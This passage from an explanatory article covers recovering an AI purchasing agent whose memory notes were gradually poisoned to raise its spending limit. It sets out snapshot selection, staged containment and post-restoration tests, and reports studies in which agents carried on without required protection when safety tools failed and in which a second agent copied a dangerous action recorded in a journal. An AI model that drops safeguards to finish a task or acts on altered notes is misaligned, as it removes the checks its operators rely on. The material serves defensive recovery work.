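The comparison with agents is loose. Network intruders often leave malware or unusual logins, while a conditioned agent makes permitted changes to its own notes. Some criminals, such as ransomware groups, reveal themselves by demanding money, which shortens the median. The start of an intrusion is also easier to define than that of a conditioning campaign, since a rise from £500 to £600 might be legitimate. And the number of sessions may matter more than the number of days, because ten sessions could take a busy agent an hour and a quiet one several weeks.

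Xiao and colleagues also reject a direct comparison between ordinary dwell times and their own results. AIR took about 7–12 seconds to recognise an incident after a check began, but it was checking the step the agent had just finished, so those times are a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice a note that had been changing for weeks.

Until someone measures dwell time in agents, the lifetime of their memories is a more cautious guide. A harmful summary that stays in memory for 365 days can affect decisions throughout that year, so the operator needs at least an occasional snapshot from before the summary was written. Keeping one snapshot a month after the first few weeks would limit storage, but restoring one could lose up to a month of good notes.

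### Choosing a snapshot

Restoring the newest snapshot loses the least work, but that snapshot may contain the fault. In a test by Zhang and Liu (2026), reported in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, a model rewrote an approved document so that it lacked a required element, and a tool then failed. Restoring the newest version brought back the faulty document in all 20 cases, while restoring the newest version that had passed a check brought back the approved one every time.

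After further editing, all 40 final documents were correct, so the final result didn't reveal the bad choice of starting point. The researchers supplied the checks, which were simple searches for required text. The experiment shows why an operator should record which snapshots passed a check, but it doesn't help with harm that no check covers.

Chen, Denis and colleagues do not resolve how to choose a trustworthy recovery point. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) offers a method for failed tasks. A model first picks a range of snapshots around the decision that went wrong, then picks one snapshot from that range. A slow campaign may have no single decision that went wrong, because the harm comes from many small changes.

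If one fixed test can separate good snapshots from bad ones, the operator can find the last good snapshot by binary search. For the purchasing agent, the test could be whether it asks for approval on a £550 order, as it should. The operator tests the middle snapshot, discards the half that cannot contain the last good one, and repeats. Five tests are enough for 20 snapshots, as long as the fault persists once it appears.

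The choice of test affects which snapshots an operator accepts as clean. The session 19 snapshot has a limit of £2,580, so it would correctly stop the £2,900 order that exposed the campaign. An operator who tested only that order would accept session 19 as clean.

### A graded response

Most alarms call for something less drastic than restoration. NIST (2016), the US standards agency, takes a similar view of ordinary cyberattacks. In its recovery guide, it says that recovery usually involves more than restoring a backup and that a system may return in stages. Federal News Network's *NIST gifts guidebook for recovering from cyber attack* quotes the guide as saying that full restoration "may not be the immediate goal". NIST also tells organisations to decide in advance who may carry out the recovery plan, according to Route Fifty's *NIST finalizes cyberattack recovery guidance* (2017).

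For the purchasing agent, the steps could be as follows. No known study has tested this division of authority on agents.

| Step | When to take it | What changes | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scrutiny | One alarm | A second check runs, and old snapshots stop expiring | Automatic |
| Fewer permissions | Repeated alarms, or one just before a payment | The agent can draft orders, but a manager must approve each one | Automatic, but only a person can lift it |
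| Halt to memory writing | Two independent signals | New notes go to a holding area | Automatic, with an immediate message to the security team |
| Partial repair | Someone has confirmed a bad entry | The limit returns to £500 | The manager responsible for the rule |
| Full restoration | Many entries are bad, or nobody can trace the damage | The whole memory returns to session 10 | That manager and the head of security together |

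The first three steps can be automatic because they are easy to reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for defending computer networks, similarly lets software take reversible measures alone but requires a person to approve irreversible ones. Before a full restoration, the operator should save the altered memory as evidence and in case the alarm was wrong.

The steps don't always have to come in this order. If an agent is sending money to a thief, the operator should cut off its access immediately. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends withdrawing credentials and blocking outside connections before investigators have located the harmful change.

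*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the response. When a judging model confirms an attack, the system restores the latest snapshot and removes one class of tools, starting with the most destructive. It returns one class after a set number of safe steps, such as five. In one agent design, the whole system cut unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% of tasks, although these figures do not measure rollback's contribution separately.

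Automatic rollback is reasonable for attacks the system catches within a few steps, because little work is lost. It suits conditioning less well because the latest snapshot may already contain the altered note, and five safe steps are little evidence of a clean state when each step of the campaign looks safe. Attacks that planted a false conversation history were among the hardest for Lin and colleagues' system to handle. In an agent that stored skills, about 56% of tasks under such an attack still ended in unsafe behaviour.

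The agent should not decide whether its own repair is finished. In *AIR*, the agent checks for incidents and carries out the repair, and both steps succeeded in more than 90% of incidents. But those incidents came from risky tasks, and the rules described the harm in advance. A purchasing agent that relies on its altered note would not flag the £2,900 order.

### Testing a restored agent

Before the agent returns to work, the operator should test it on a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. The answers must come from the signed baseline and other protected records, since the agent's memory may still be wrong.

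| Test | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An order for £550 | The agent asks a manager | The limit is still too high |
| An order for £450 | The order goes through | The repair made the agent too cautious |
| An order from a barred supplier | The agent refuses | The snapshot brought back an old permission |
| A retry of an order already placed | The agent finds the earlier order | The record of the order is missing |
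| An order for £550 while the approval service is down | The agent waits | The agent skips approval when a tool fails |
| A question about a delivery address | The agent gives the current address | The repair deleted useful notes |

The test with the failed approval service matters because agents sometimes drop a safeguard to finish a task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made protective tools fail during file, upload and database tasks. Agents carried on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the failures were random. They completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that checked only for task completion would have passed most of them.

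The operator should also test a fresh agent that can read everything the old one left behind. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), one agent acted on a withdrawn policy and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent repeated the first agent's dangerous action in 42 of 62 runs, even though it never retrieved the policy itself. Filtering what the second agent read reduced this to 13 of 62 runs.

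Each case needs repeated runs because a language model's answers vary. If the agent stops the £550 order 59 times out of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that it would let such an order through less than 5% of the time. The tests should use a simulated supplier and a disposable copy of the memory so that they don't buy anything or leave new notes behind.

The agent could pass these tests and still have faults they don't cover, so it should regain its powers gradually. It could first draft orders for a manager to approve, then resume writing to memory with each change reviewed, and only later place small orders alone. The operator should keep the session 10 snapshot throughout, in case the wrong limit returns.
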